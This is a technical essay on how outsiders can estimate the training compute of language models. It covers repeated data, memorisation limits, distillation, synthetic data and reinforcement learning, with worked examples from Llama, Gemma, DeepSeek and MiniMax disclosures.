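Suitable collections of large models don't exist. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main collections used in the field. Most contain small networks, including more than a million that each store a single image. One of the few transformer collections has 10 pretrained image models and 240 fine-tuned versions. Han and colleagues conclude that research on larger models usually covers only part of the weights or uses undertrained snapshots.

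Building a collection of large language models would take a huge amount of compute. DSiRe had ninety examples in its smaller ranges. Training that many models with the compute of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the EU threshold for a single model. The resulting predictor might still fail on models from any developer who used a different training recipe. Leading developers don't disclose their full recipes, and they change them from one generation to the next.

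Methods that recover other information from a language model's weights may need the length of training as an input. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for text that could substitute for a model's secret fine-tuning data. They assume that the analyst has the base model and knows the number of fine-tuning steps.

Open projects such as OLMo 2 and Pythia publish many snapshots with known token counts, which could be used to train a predictor of token count. But these snapshots come from a small number of runs, and those from the same run are closely related. The learning rate also falls over much of each run, so the predictor could learn to detect a low learning rate instead of a high token count.

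## Can repeated data be told from new data?

Training compute depends on the number of tokens processed, including repeats, but what the model learns also depends on how many were unique. A second pass over a document usually teaches the model less than a new document would. A token count estimated from the loss therefore measures how much new text would have produced the same loss. If the developer repeated its data many times, that estimate is lower than the number of tokens processed.

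### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of passes over the same text. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it, and approximated the total as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla loss formula. R* is a constant, about 15.4 when fitted to 182 training runs. At that value, each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before, and D′ cannot exceed 16.4 times U.

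Suppose a developer has 1 trillion unique tokens. After 4 passes, R is 3 and D′ is 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 3.7 trillion, close to the 4 trillion processed. After 40 passes, D′ is only 15.2 trillion, for 40 trillion tokens processed. The fortieth pass uses as much compute as the first but adds the equivalent of 0.08 trillion fresh tokens. Even with a perfect measurement of the loss and perfect constants, an analyst would understate the training compute of the 40-pass run by 62 per cent.

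Many combinations of unique tokens and passes give the same D′, and so the same predicted loss. The table below lists four of them for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Unique tokens | Passes | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.2 trillion | 1 | 15.2 trillion | 7.3 × 10^23 |
| 5 trillion | 3.2 | 15.9 trillion | 7.6 × 10^23 |
| 2 trillion | 9.6 | 19.2 trillion | 9.2 × 10^23 |
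| 1 trillion | 40 | 40 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 |

A few passes over the data barely affect the compute estimate. Beam's pretraining averaged 1.73 passes, and under the formula the 23.8 trillion tokens processed are equivalent to 23.6 trillion fresh ones. The estimate is badly wrong only when the developer has little unique text relative to the amount of training.

The European Commission gives an example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 epochs on 61 billion tokens. The Commission counts every pass in full, so the model processes 10 trillion tokens and uses about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the formula, those 10 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 1 trillion new ones. An estimate from loss would therefore be about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as one sign of a general-purpose model.

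Knowing the number of unique tokens isn't enough to determine the number of passes, because the loss hardly changes in the later ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion effective tokens, an error of 0.01 nats in the loss in either direction gives estimates from 7 to 42 trillion effective tokens. With 1 trillion unique tokens, the lower estimate corresponds to about 9 passes. The upper estimate exceeds the formula's ceiling of 16.4 trillion for that many unique tokens, so the measurement sets no upper limit on the number of passes.

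Small numbers of passes are just as hard to detect. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion fresh tokens and another for four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher, or about 0.01 nats. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports an even smaller difference between two passes over 25 billion tokens and one pass over 50 billion. The loss was 1.0308 bits per byte with repeated data and 1.0296 with fresh data. Changing the repeated-data loss by 0.002 in either direction moved the estimated value of a repeated token to as little as 0.63 or as much as 1.12 fresh tokens.

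### Is the constant of 15 still right?

The formula assumes that extra passes over the data can stop lowering the loss but never raise it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that loss eventually rose when a model trained for too many passes, but they left most such runs out of the fit. They expected that suitable regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, could prevent the rise.

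Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With a standard training recipe, both extra passes over the data and extra parameters eventually raised the loss. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together, loss fell steadily as the models grew. The largest models needed a weight decay about 30 times the usual 0.1.

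Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss further. They estimate that with unlimited compute, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best recipe. An outsider who doesn't know the developer's recipe could therefore mistake a small dataset used well for a much larger one.

In 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a formula that allows repetition to do harm. It counts repeated tokens as fresh in the data term and then adds a penalty to the loss:

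P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token. P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 nats at the usual weight decay and 70 per cent lower at ten times that weight decay. In their experiments at the usual weight decay, this formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss among runs with repeated data, compared with 58 per cent for the 2023 formula.

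Lovelace and colleagues also refitted R* in the older formula and got values from 7.8 to 23.8, depending on the training runs. The table shows how many fresh tokens each version gives for the example with 1 trillion unique tokens.

| Formula and constants | After 4 passes | After 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, R* = 15.4 | 3.7 trillion | 15.2 trillion |
| Same formula, usual weight decay, R* = 7.8 | 3.5 trillion | 8.7 trillion |
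| Same formula, strong weight decay, R* = 14.0 | 3.7 trillion | 14.1 trillion |
| Same formula, refitted to the 2023 runs, R* = 23.8 | 3.8 trillion | 20.2 trillion |
| Penalty formula, 8 billion parameters | 3.8 trillion | 8.5 trillion |
| Penalty formula, 70 billion parameters | 2.4 trillion | 0.2 trillion |

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the versions nearly agree after 4 passes and differ by a factor of more than two after 40. In the last row, 40 passes leave the model worse than a single pass would. The penalty formula comes from models of at most about 1 billion parameters trained for up to 16 passes, so its figures for 40 passes are extrapolations.

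The penalty formula predicts that the Commission's 164-epoch example would end with a loss that a single pass over about 27 billion tokens, less than half the dataset, could match. A developer would be unlikely to continue for 164 epochs if the model were getting so much worse. More likely, the formula is inaccurate that far outside its range, or the developer used a training recipe that made repetition less harmful.

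Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated tokens more directly, by comparing repeated runs with single-pass runs of the same model size. They used models with 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after four or five passes when the model processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it processed 300 per parameter. The 2023 formula gives about 25 passes for every model.

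Heavily overtrained models may tolerate more repetition. Chai and Xiong's fitted trend gives about 21 passes at 5,000 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the 40-pass example, but their experiments stopped at 300 tokens per parameter. They note that Qin and colleagues found the opposite trend in another 2026 study, using a different method and weight decay tuned for each run. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

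The effect of repetition also depends on the type and order of the data. Chai and Xiong found that a small model's loss on code rose by 0.16 bits per byte between its lowest point and the sixteenth pass, while its loss on books did not rise. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset each time. Both orders process the same tokens the same number of times, so they use the same compute.

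*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when a model is fine-tuned on examples of long step-by-step reasoning, more passes over a small set can beat a single pass over a larger one at equal compute. A formula for pretraining therefore can't be applied to all of a model's training.

### Could memorisation reveal the repetition?

A model trained 40 times on the same trillion tokens has had more chances to memorise its training text than a model that saw 15 trillion tokens once. It might therefore predict that text noticeably better than similar text it has never seen, even if both models have the same loss on new text.

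*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures models' capacity to memorise by training small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no general patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

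Dividing this capacity by the number of unique tokens gives an upper limit on how much a model can memorise about the average token. This therefore limits how much lower the model's loss can be on training text than on comparable new text.

| Training history | Unique tokens per parameter | Largest average difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15.2 trillion tokens once | 1,900 | 0.0013 |
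| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens 40 times | 125 | 0.020 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 61 billion tokens 164 times | 23 | 0.11 |

Heavy overtraining on varied text weakens the signal because the same capacity covers more tokens. The limit for the 40-pass model is 15 times that for the single-pass model, but it is only 0.02 nats. The true difference is probably smaller, because a model also uses its parameters to store general patterns. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that memorisation of particular passages increased until the model reached capacity, then decreased as it began to generalise.

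The capacity itself is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would reduce every limit in the table to less than a quarter of its size.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether memorisation shows which passages a model trained on. Their test guesses that a passage was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a chosen cutoff, and it became less accurate as the dataset grew relative to the model. Their fitted formula, which they checked on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, predicts results no better than chance above roughly 100 tokens per parameter. The formula uses the size of the dataset, so only unique tokens count towards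 this ratio. Both 8-billion-parameter histories are above 100, so the test would probably fail on both. It is more likely to work on the 164-epoch model, which has 23 unique tokens per parameter.

Averaging over many passages could reveal a difference too small to detect in a single passage. But the analyst would need a large sample known to be in the training data and a similar sample known not to be, and a weights-only release identifies neither. A difference in difficulty of 0.02 nats between the two samples could hide the signal from 40 passes or be mistaken for it.

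Deduplication, the removal of copied passages before training, takes away the most obvious evidence of repetition, because fewer passages then occur often enough for the model to recite them. Without deduplication, a widely copied passage such as a software licence may appear thousands of times in a single pass, and the model may learn to recite it. The recitation is evidence that the passage was common, but it does not establish that the developer repeated the whole dataset.

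A model may complete a passage correctly without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their training text and asked models to complete passages from their opening words. When the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. These correct completions therefore came from general knowledge of language, as when a model continues a familiar phrase or a sequence of numbers.

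Finding no gap between seen and unseen text doesn't rule out repetition either. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the data several times in a row, the gap nearly disappeared, although the model had seen every token as often as in the other runs.

At best, a clear measurement of memorisation would give an upper bound on the number of unique tokens. If an 8-billion-parameter model had memorised an average of 0.03 bits per training token, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter would allow at most about 1 trillion unique tokens. Training compute also depends on the number of passes, and once the model's capacity is full, further passes can't increase the total it has memorised. The embedding rows of unused tokens do keep shrinking during repeated passes, but outsiders rarely know the settings needed to interpret them.

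## How much compute do distillation and synthetic data hide?

Repeated tokens count towards the released model's D, but 6ND leaves out compute spent on other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and 6ND covers only the student's training. It also leaves out the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training text that a model wrote or reworded.

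The student's 6ND leaves out three costs. Someone had to train the teacher. The teacher then had to write text, or calculate probabilities, for the student to learn from. Developers also throw away some of what the teacher writes, often because it fails a check, and the discarded text took as much compute per token as the rest. Adding these costs to the student's own training gives

C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T G + 6N_T D_T

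N_S and N_T are the active parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each processes in training. G is the number of tokens the teacher generates or processes for the student, including any the developer discards. G has a factor of 2 instead of 6 because running a model takes only the forward pass.

Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them once.

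| Cost | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Generating 1 trillion tokens and keeping them all | 8 × 10^23 |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens and keeping one in ten | 8 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher, if it processed 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Generating the text takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student on it, or 167 times as much if the developer keeps one token in ten. The student's files would be the same size in either case.

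These ratios depend heavily on the teacher's size. If the developer keeps all the generated text and trains on it once, generation takes as much compute as training when the teacher has three times as many active parameters as the student. An 8-billion-parameter teacher generating text for a student of the same size adds only a third to the student's compute. The formula also leaves out attention, processing the teacher's prompts, and any model that checks the answers. But a developer who can spot a bad answer early can stop generating it and save part of the compute that discarded answers would use.

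### Text, probabilities and the student's own answers

The simplest form of distillation is ordinary training on text the teacher generated. This requires only the text from the teacher, so a developer can generate a dataset once and train many students on it.

A developer can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. The teacher reads existing text, and the student learns from its next-token probabilities at each position. *Gemma 2* (2024), on an earlier generation of Google's open models, describes training the student to minimise

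−Σ P_T(x) × log P_S(x)

where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token x, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training is the special case in which the token that actually came next has a probability of 1 and all others have 0. The teacher's version carries more information per token, because it includes how plausible the alternatives were.

Processing a token takes the teacher as much compute as generating one, but the resulting probabilities take up far more space than the token itself. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the full probabilities for a single 16,000-token answer at 4.8 GB. At that rate, a trillion tokens would need about 300 million GB. Developers can instead store a small sample of the probabilities, or run the teacher alongside the student and store nothing.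 They can reuse stored probabilities for several students, but a teacher that runs alongside has to process the text again for each one.

The third method is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token. The student learns from its own mistakes, which a fixed set of teacher answers may not contain. The student has to generate new answers throughout training, because its old ones no longer reflect what it would write. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), which distils pruned models, uses fixed text instead and notes that on-policy generation would substantially raise the compute per step.

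Zhang and colleagues count the compute for each answer as one student update, two student forward passes and one teacher forward pass. One of the student's forward passes writes the answer and the other recalculates its probabilities. Since an update costs about 6N_S per token and a forward pass about 2N, the total per token is

10N_S + 2N_T

With the 8-billion-parameter student and the 400-billion-parameter teacher, this comes to 880 billion FLOP per token, 18 times the 48 billion that 6N_S gives. If the teacher is the same size as the student, the total is 12N_S, twice the 6N_S estimate.

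Their experiments also show that a comparison can depend on which compute is counted. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student on its own answers, with a teacher of the same size, and separately on text written by the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B. They report 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP for the first run and 2.2 × 10^20 for the second, but the second figure omits the compute used to generate the text. If no answers were discarded, generation would add about 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and the second run would take far more compute than the first. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the omitted compute would be about six times the reported figure.

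The on-policy run also took 148 hours on eight A100 chips, compared with 57 hours for the run on teacher text. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, those times imply utilisation of about 14 per cent for the on-policy run and 43 per cent for the teacher-text run. An analyst who assumed the same utilisation for both would therefore overestimate the on-policy run's compute relative to the other's.

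How much a student improves isn't a good measure of the compute used to train it either. Zhang and colleagues found that ten steps of training on only the first 256 tokens of each answer raised the 8-billion-parameter student's score on a mathematics competition from about 5 to 23.5 per cent, using 5.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Training on full answers took 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, 47 times as much, to reach a similar score.

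### When distillation saves compute

Whether distilling a good small model saves compute, as developers often say it does, depends on which parts of the teacher's compute they count. *Distillation Scaling Laws* tested this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, and the fitted law predicted their losses to within about 1 per cent.

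If the teacher already exists and the compute used to run it isn't counted, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training on the same compute budget, up to a limit that grows with the student's size. Beyond that limit, ordinary training does at least as well. If the budget includes the teacher's forward passes, the choice of teacher matters more, because a better teacher may also be larger and take more compute to run.

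If the compute budget must also cover training the teacher, ordinary training always produces a better model than distillation. Distillation then makes sense only if the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching a family of models.

The study also calculated how a developer should divide a compute budget that covers the whole process. The last column below shows how that division affects an outsider's estimate.

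| Student size | Total compute (FLOP) | Best division | Share captured by the student's 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion | Up to about 10^21 | Mostly training the teacher | A small part |
| Up to about 3 billion | 10^25 or more | Training the student and running the teacher, about equally | About half |
| 10 billion or more | Up to about 10^21 | Mostly training the student | Most of it |
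| 10 billion or more | 10^25 or more | Training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher, about equally | About a third |

The rows for 10^25 FLOP extrapolate far beyond the study's data, since even its largest model, trained on the most tokens, would have used only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The table also shows the most efficient choice for a developer starting from nothing. A company that already has a large model in service may use it far more than the table's figures suggest.

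Distillation also distorts estimates based on loss. When it works well, the student reaches a lower loss than it would from ordinary training on the same number of tokens. An analyst who solved the Chinchilla formula for D would therefore mistake the teacher's contribution for extra training tokens.

### What developers disclose

Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B in a single step and then training what was left on the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, according to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024). The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists up to 9 trillion training tokens, with 370,000 H100 hours for the 1B model and 460,000 for the 3B. It also lists 86,000 hours for generating the teachers' probabilities, a figure that developers seldom report separately.

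| Work behind Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | FLOP | In the card's hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 1B student on 9 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Training the 3B student on 9 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Running the teachers, 86,000 hours at full 16-bit speed | At most 3.1 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 70B on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |

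The fourth row matters most for the students' own training history, because their weights started as part of the 8-billion-parameter model's. The 1B model's 6ND is less than a tenth of the compute that went into its weights, even not counting the 70-billion-parameter teacher.

The 86,000 hours also limit how much text the larger teacher can have processed. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over 9 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the chips could have done in that time at their full 16-bit speed. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles that speed, the model could have processed at most about 4.4 trillion tokens. So either the larger teacher processed less than half of the training text, or the hours listed for training include some of its work. Those hours could include other work, since 6ND accounts for only about 5 per cent of the chips' peak for the 1B model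 and 11 per cent for the 3B.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) discloses much more about the student models than about their teacher. It gives the type and number of chips used for each student, along with training token counts of 14 trillion for the 27-billion-parameter model, 12 trillion for the 12-billion, 4 trillion for the 4-billion and 2 trillion for the 1-billion. All four learned from a teacher's probabilities for 256 tokens, sampled at each position from a vocabulary of about 262,000. The sections on pretraining and infrastructure don't name the teacher or give its size, and the section on post-training mentions only a "large" instruction-tuned teacher.

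Depending on its unknown size, the teacher could account for most of the total compute. By 6ND, training the 27-billion-parameter student took 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher with 81 billion active parameters would have used as much again just to read the 14 trillion tokens, and one with 400 billion would have used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The 400-billion teacher's compute alone would be above the EU threshold, although whether the law counts it is a separate question. If the smaller Gemma models reused the same stored probabilities, the family would share this compute.

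The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* disputes that small students generally learn best from small teachers, a common view that would put some limit on the teacher's size. It suggests that this view comes from experiments in which a weaker teacher helps by keeping the student from overfitting.

Disclosure doesn't always improve with newer models. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists types of pretraining data, such as web documents, code and images, and gives a cutoff date of January 2025. That description doesn't give a token count or mention a teacher model, though the card links to a separate technical report.

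#### DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

DeepSeek made six small reasoning models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text from its much larger R1 system. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the dataset has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and DeepSeek trained each model on it two or three times. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B this way took 4 to 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute Meta used to pretrain it.

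About 600,000 of the examples involve reasoning. To make them, DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. It also removed answers that mixed languages or were hard to read, and used another of its models to judge some of the rest. Its description of the dataset doesn't include the share of answers it rejected.

DeepSeek does report spending about 5,000 H800 hours on creating the data. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, that allows at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. A teacher with 37 billion active parameters needs only 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP to write 4.3 billion tokens. The reported hours are therefore equally consistent with 2 per cent utilisation if DeepSeek kept every token and 18 per cent if it kept one in ten. Chip-hours alone can't distinguish slow generation from discarded answers. The calculation is also rough because DeepSeek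 reused some of the other 200,000 examples from an earlier dataset.

The 5,000 hours are about 3 per cent of the 147,000 in DeepSeek's cost table, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning for R1 and its predecessor. The table leaves out the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, the base model for both. Since all six students and R1 trained on the same examples, there is no obvious way to divide the compute among them.

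Qwen3-8B combines two of the methods. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that Alibaba trained it first on answers from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a teacher with 22 billion active parameters, and then on its own answers, scored by that teacher. The student skipped the reinforcement learning its teacher went through. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the second, on-policy stage takes about 124 billion FLOP per token, 2.6 times the student's 6N. To get a total, an outsider would still need that stage's token count.

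#### Synthetic text in pretraining

Synthetic data is now also used in pretraining, where the volumes are much larger. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* describes filtering public web text with models, rewording some of it and translating good English documents into other languages. The resulting dataset supplied part of the pretraining text for Trinity Large.

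DatologyAI gives a figure of 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for its own 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on a random trillion of these tokens. That figure is exactly 6ND, so it excludes the compute used for writing, translating or filtering the text. The omission affects the company's main claim, that its models match strong competitors with 4 to 10 times less training compute.

The effect of synthetic data on the claim depends on how much of the text is synthetic and the size of the models that generated it. Suppose half of the trillion tokens were synthetic. Generating them with an 8-billion-parameter model would add 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 17 per cent, to the training compute. Using a 70-billion-parameter model would add 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cut the trained model's advantage over SmolLM3 from a factor of about 4 to less than 2.

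Even these figures include only the compute for generating the text the model used. Generating half of the whole dataset with the 8-billion-parameter generator would take 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the model's training compute. Attributing all of that to one small model seems unfair when other models use the same dataset, but leaving it out of every model's total means it is never counted. Filtering raises the same problem, since a developer has to run a model over the rejected documents as well as the ones that are kept.

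### Distillation through a rival's interface

A developer can distil a model without having its weights. Companies sell access to their models through APIs, and a customer can save the answers and train another model on them. In 2026, US laboratories accused competitors of doing this.

An interface mostly limits the customer to training on the text the teacher writes. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote and, as Zhang and colleagues note, a vocabulary that both models share. A rival's interface is unlikely to provide both.

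For a compute estimate, the main difference is that the rival's chips generate the answers. The student model's developer records a bill instead of chip-hours, so even a complete record of its own chips would not include this compute.

The hidden compute can be small. Suppose a developer collects 10 million answers of 5,000 tokens each from a model with 400 billion active parameters. Generating these 50 billion tokens takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and training an 8-billion-parameter student on them for one pass takes 2.4 × 10^21. The total is about 6 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining compute. Even less data can be useful, as DeepSeek showed by training its student models on a dataset of only 4.3 billion tokens.

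So a well-founded accusation of this kind wouldn't imply that the accused developer had hidden a large amount of its own compute. The developer benefits from the teacher's training, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example, without needing the chips to do that training itself. The accuser could tell from its logs how many tokens an account received, but not how many of them the customer kept or how many times it trained on them.

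### Can a released model reveal its teacher?

A student model's output sometimes gives the teacher's name as its own or repeats the teacher's phrasing and formatting. Neither sign is conclusive, because a model can also learn these from chatbot answers, which are now common on the web. Developers can also remove the evidence. Google DeepMind, for example, filtered Gemma 3's post-training data to remove examples in which a model misidentifies itself.

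A shared vocabulary can also suggest distillation, because comparing a teacher's and a student's probabilities token by token is simplest when both use the same tokens. Gemma 3 uses the Gemini 2.0 tokenizer, which is consistent with a Gemini teacher. But DatologyAI uses the Llama 3.2 tokenizer for models it trained from scratch, so a shared vocabulary is weak evidence by itself. Pruning may leave better evidence, because a pruned model such as Llama 3.2 1B starts with weights taken from its parent.

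Even knowing the teacher for certain wouldn't be enough to calculate the compute. DeepSeek names its teacher and publishes the teacher's size, but the number of discarded answers is still unknown. If a teacher is available only through an interface, its number of active parameters may be unknown too, in which case both N_T and G must be guessed.

The student's loss doesn't help estimate the teacher's training compute either. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found that the teacher's size and training tokens affect the student only through the teacher's own loss, so two teachers with the same loss should produce equally good students, however much compute went into each. Past some point, a stronger teacher also makes the student worse, so a strong and a weak teacher can produce students with the same loss.

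The refitted Chinchilla formula gives an idea of how much training compute can differ between two equally good teachers. The first teacher below has Chinchilla's size and token count, and the second is a smaller, heavily overtrained model with the same predicted loss.

| Teacher | Training tokens | Training the teacher (FLOP) | Reading 1 trillion tokens for a student (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
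| 20 billion parameters | 16 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 |

The smaller teacher took more than three times as much compute to train as the larger one but takes less than a third as much to run. An outsider who counted only the compute used to run each teacher would conclude that the larger teacher's student took more compute, but adding the compute used to train each teacher would reverse that ranking.

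## How much compute does reinforcement learning add, and does it show in the weights?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers instead of a teacher's, and generating them takes compute that the pretraining token count doesn't reflect. Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning, for example, took more than twice the chip-hours of its pretraining.

### One round of reinforcement learning

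In each round of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, called rollouts, to each question in a batch. A program or another model scores the answers. The training program then updates the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the settings for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3's base model. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions, or 8,192 answers. The training program used simple rules to score each answer on whether its final answer was correct and properly formatted. It then subtracted the mean score for that question and divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, a correct answer's score becomes +1.7 and a wrong one's becomes −0.6. The program split each round's answers into 16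 batches and updated the model once per batch, so R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took 650 rounds and 5.3 million answers.

The compute for reinforcement learning is roughly

C ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

where N is the number of active parameters. If the developer trains once on every token, that is 8N per token. DeepSeek also penalised R1-Zero for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which had to read every answer. This adds another 2N, for a total of 10N.

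Developers generate more tokens than they train on when they discard some answers. For example, they may discard all the answers to a question if every answer gets the same score, because the model learns nothing from them. Even without a reference copy, generation and training together take 10N FLOPs per token trained on if the developer trains on half of the generated tokens, and 26N if the developer trains on a tenth.

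Scoring the model's answers can also add compute. Checking a numerical answer against a known solution takes almost none, but many tasks need another model as a judge. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models, describes reserving 32 Nvidia B200 chips for such a judge throughout each reinforcement learning stage and counts them separately.

2N underestimates the compute needed for long answers because it leaves out attention. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes an open-weight reasoning model with 45.9 billion active parameters and a form of attention that takes less compute. Its developer, MiniMax, calculates that M1 needs about a quarter as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. By 2N alone, M1 would need 24 per cent more than R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. If MiniMax's figure is right, R1 needs at least five times as much compute at that length as 2N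 gives. The error is much smaller for answers of a few thousand tokens.

### Why chip-hours and FLOP give different shares

Generation takes few operations but a lot of chip time, much of it spent waiting for memory. Most experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 80 chips, 64 to generate answers and 16 to update the model. If no answers are discarded, the formula attributes only a quarter of the FLOP to generation, which used 80 per cent of the chips. Each training chip therefore did about 12 times as much arithmetic as each generating chip.

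Chips can also wait for new parameters. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run spread across several locations in which sending an updated 32-billion-parameter model to the generating chips took 14 minutes per round on average.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 hours on H800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the 2.66 million hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pretraining the base model. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, the model generated about 43 billion tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, that is 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, only 0.5 per cent of the 3.3 × 10^24 that 6ND gives for pretraining. These figures imply that reinforcement learning used about 4 per cent of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput, while pretraining used about 35 per cent.

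The average answer length is an assumption, but it can't exceed DeepSeek's caps of 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 afterwards. If every answer had reached the cap, reinforcement learning would have used only 2.4 per cent as much FLOP as pretraining, excluding attention, which would add a lot at those lengths.

### Disclosed budgets

DeepSeek's use of compute for post-training grew quickly. The original DeepSeek-V3 used 5,000 chip-hours for all its post-training, or 0.2 per cent of its pretraining hours. R1 used 41,000 chip-hours, not counting those for R1-Zero and for creating training examples. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek first disclosed the total cost, $294,000, in the supplement to the version published in *Nature*. That figure excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter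 model, which ran on different chips.

MiniMax trained M1 with reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips for three weeks, or about 260,000 chip-hours, at a rental cost of $534,700. Before that, it continued pretraining an earlier model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP by 6ND. At 35 per cent utilisation, that would have taken about 1.7 million chip-hours, so reinforcement learning would have added about 16 per cent in chip-hours. If reinforcement learning ran at 5 per cent utilisation, it would have added only 2 per cent in FLOP. Both percentages would be lower if they included the earlier model's pretraining.

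*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost, but its budget summary doesn't specify whether "cost" means chip-hours, money or FLOP. If it means chip-hours and refers to the original V3 pretraining, the budget was more than 266,000 chip-hours.

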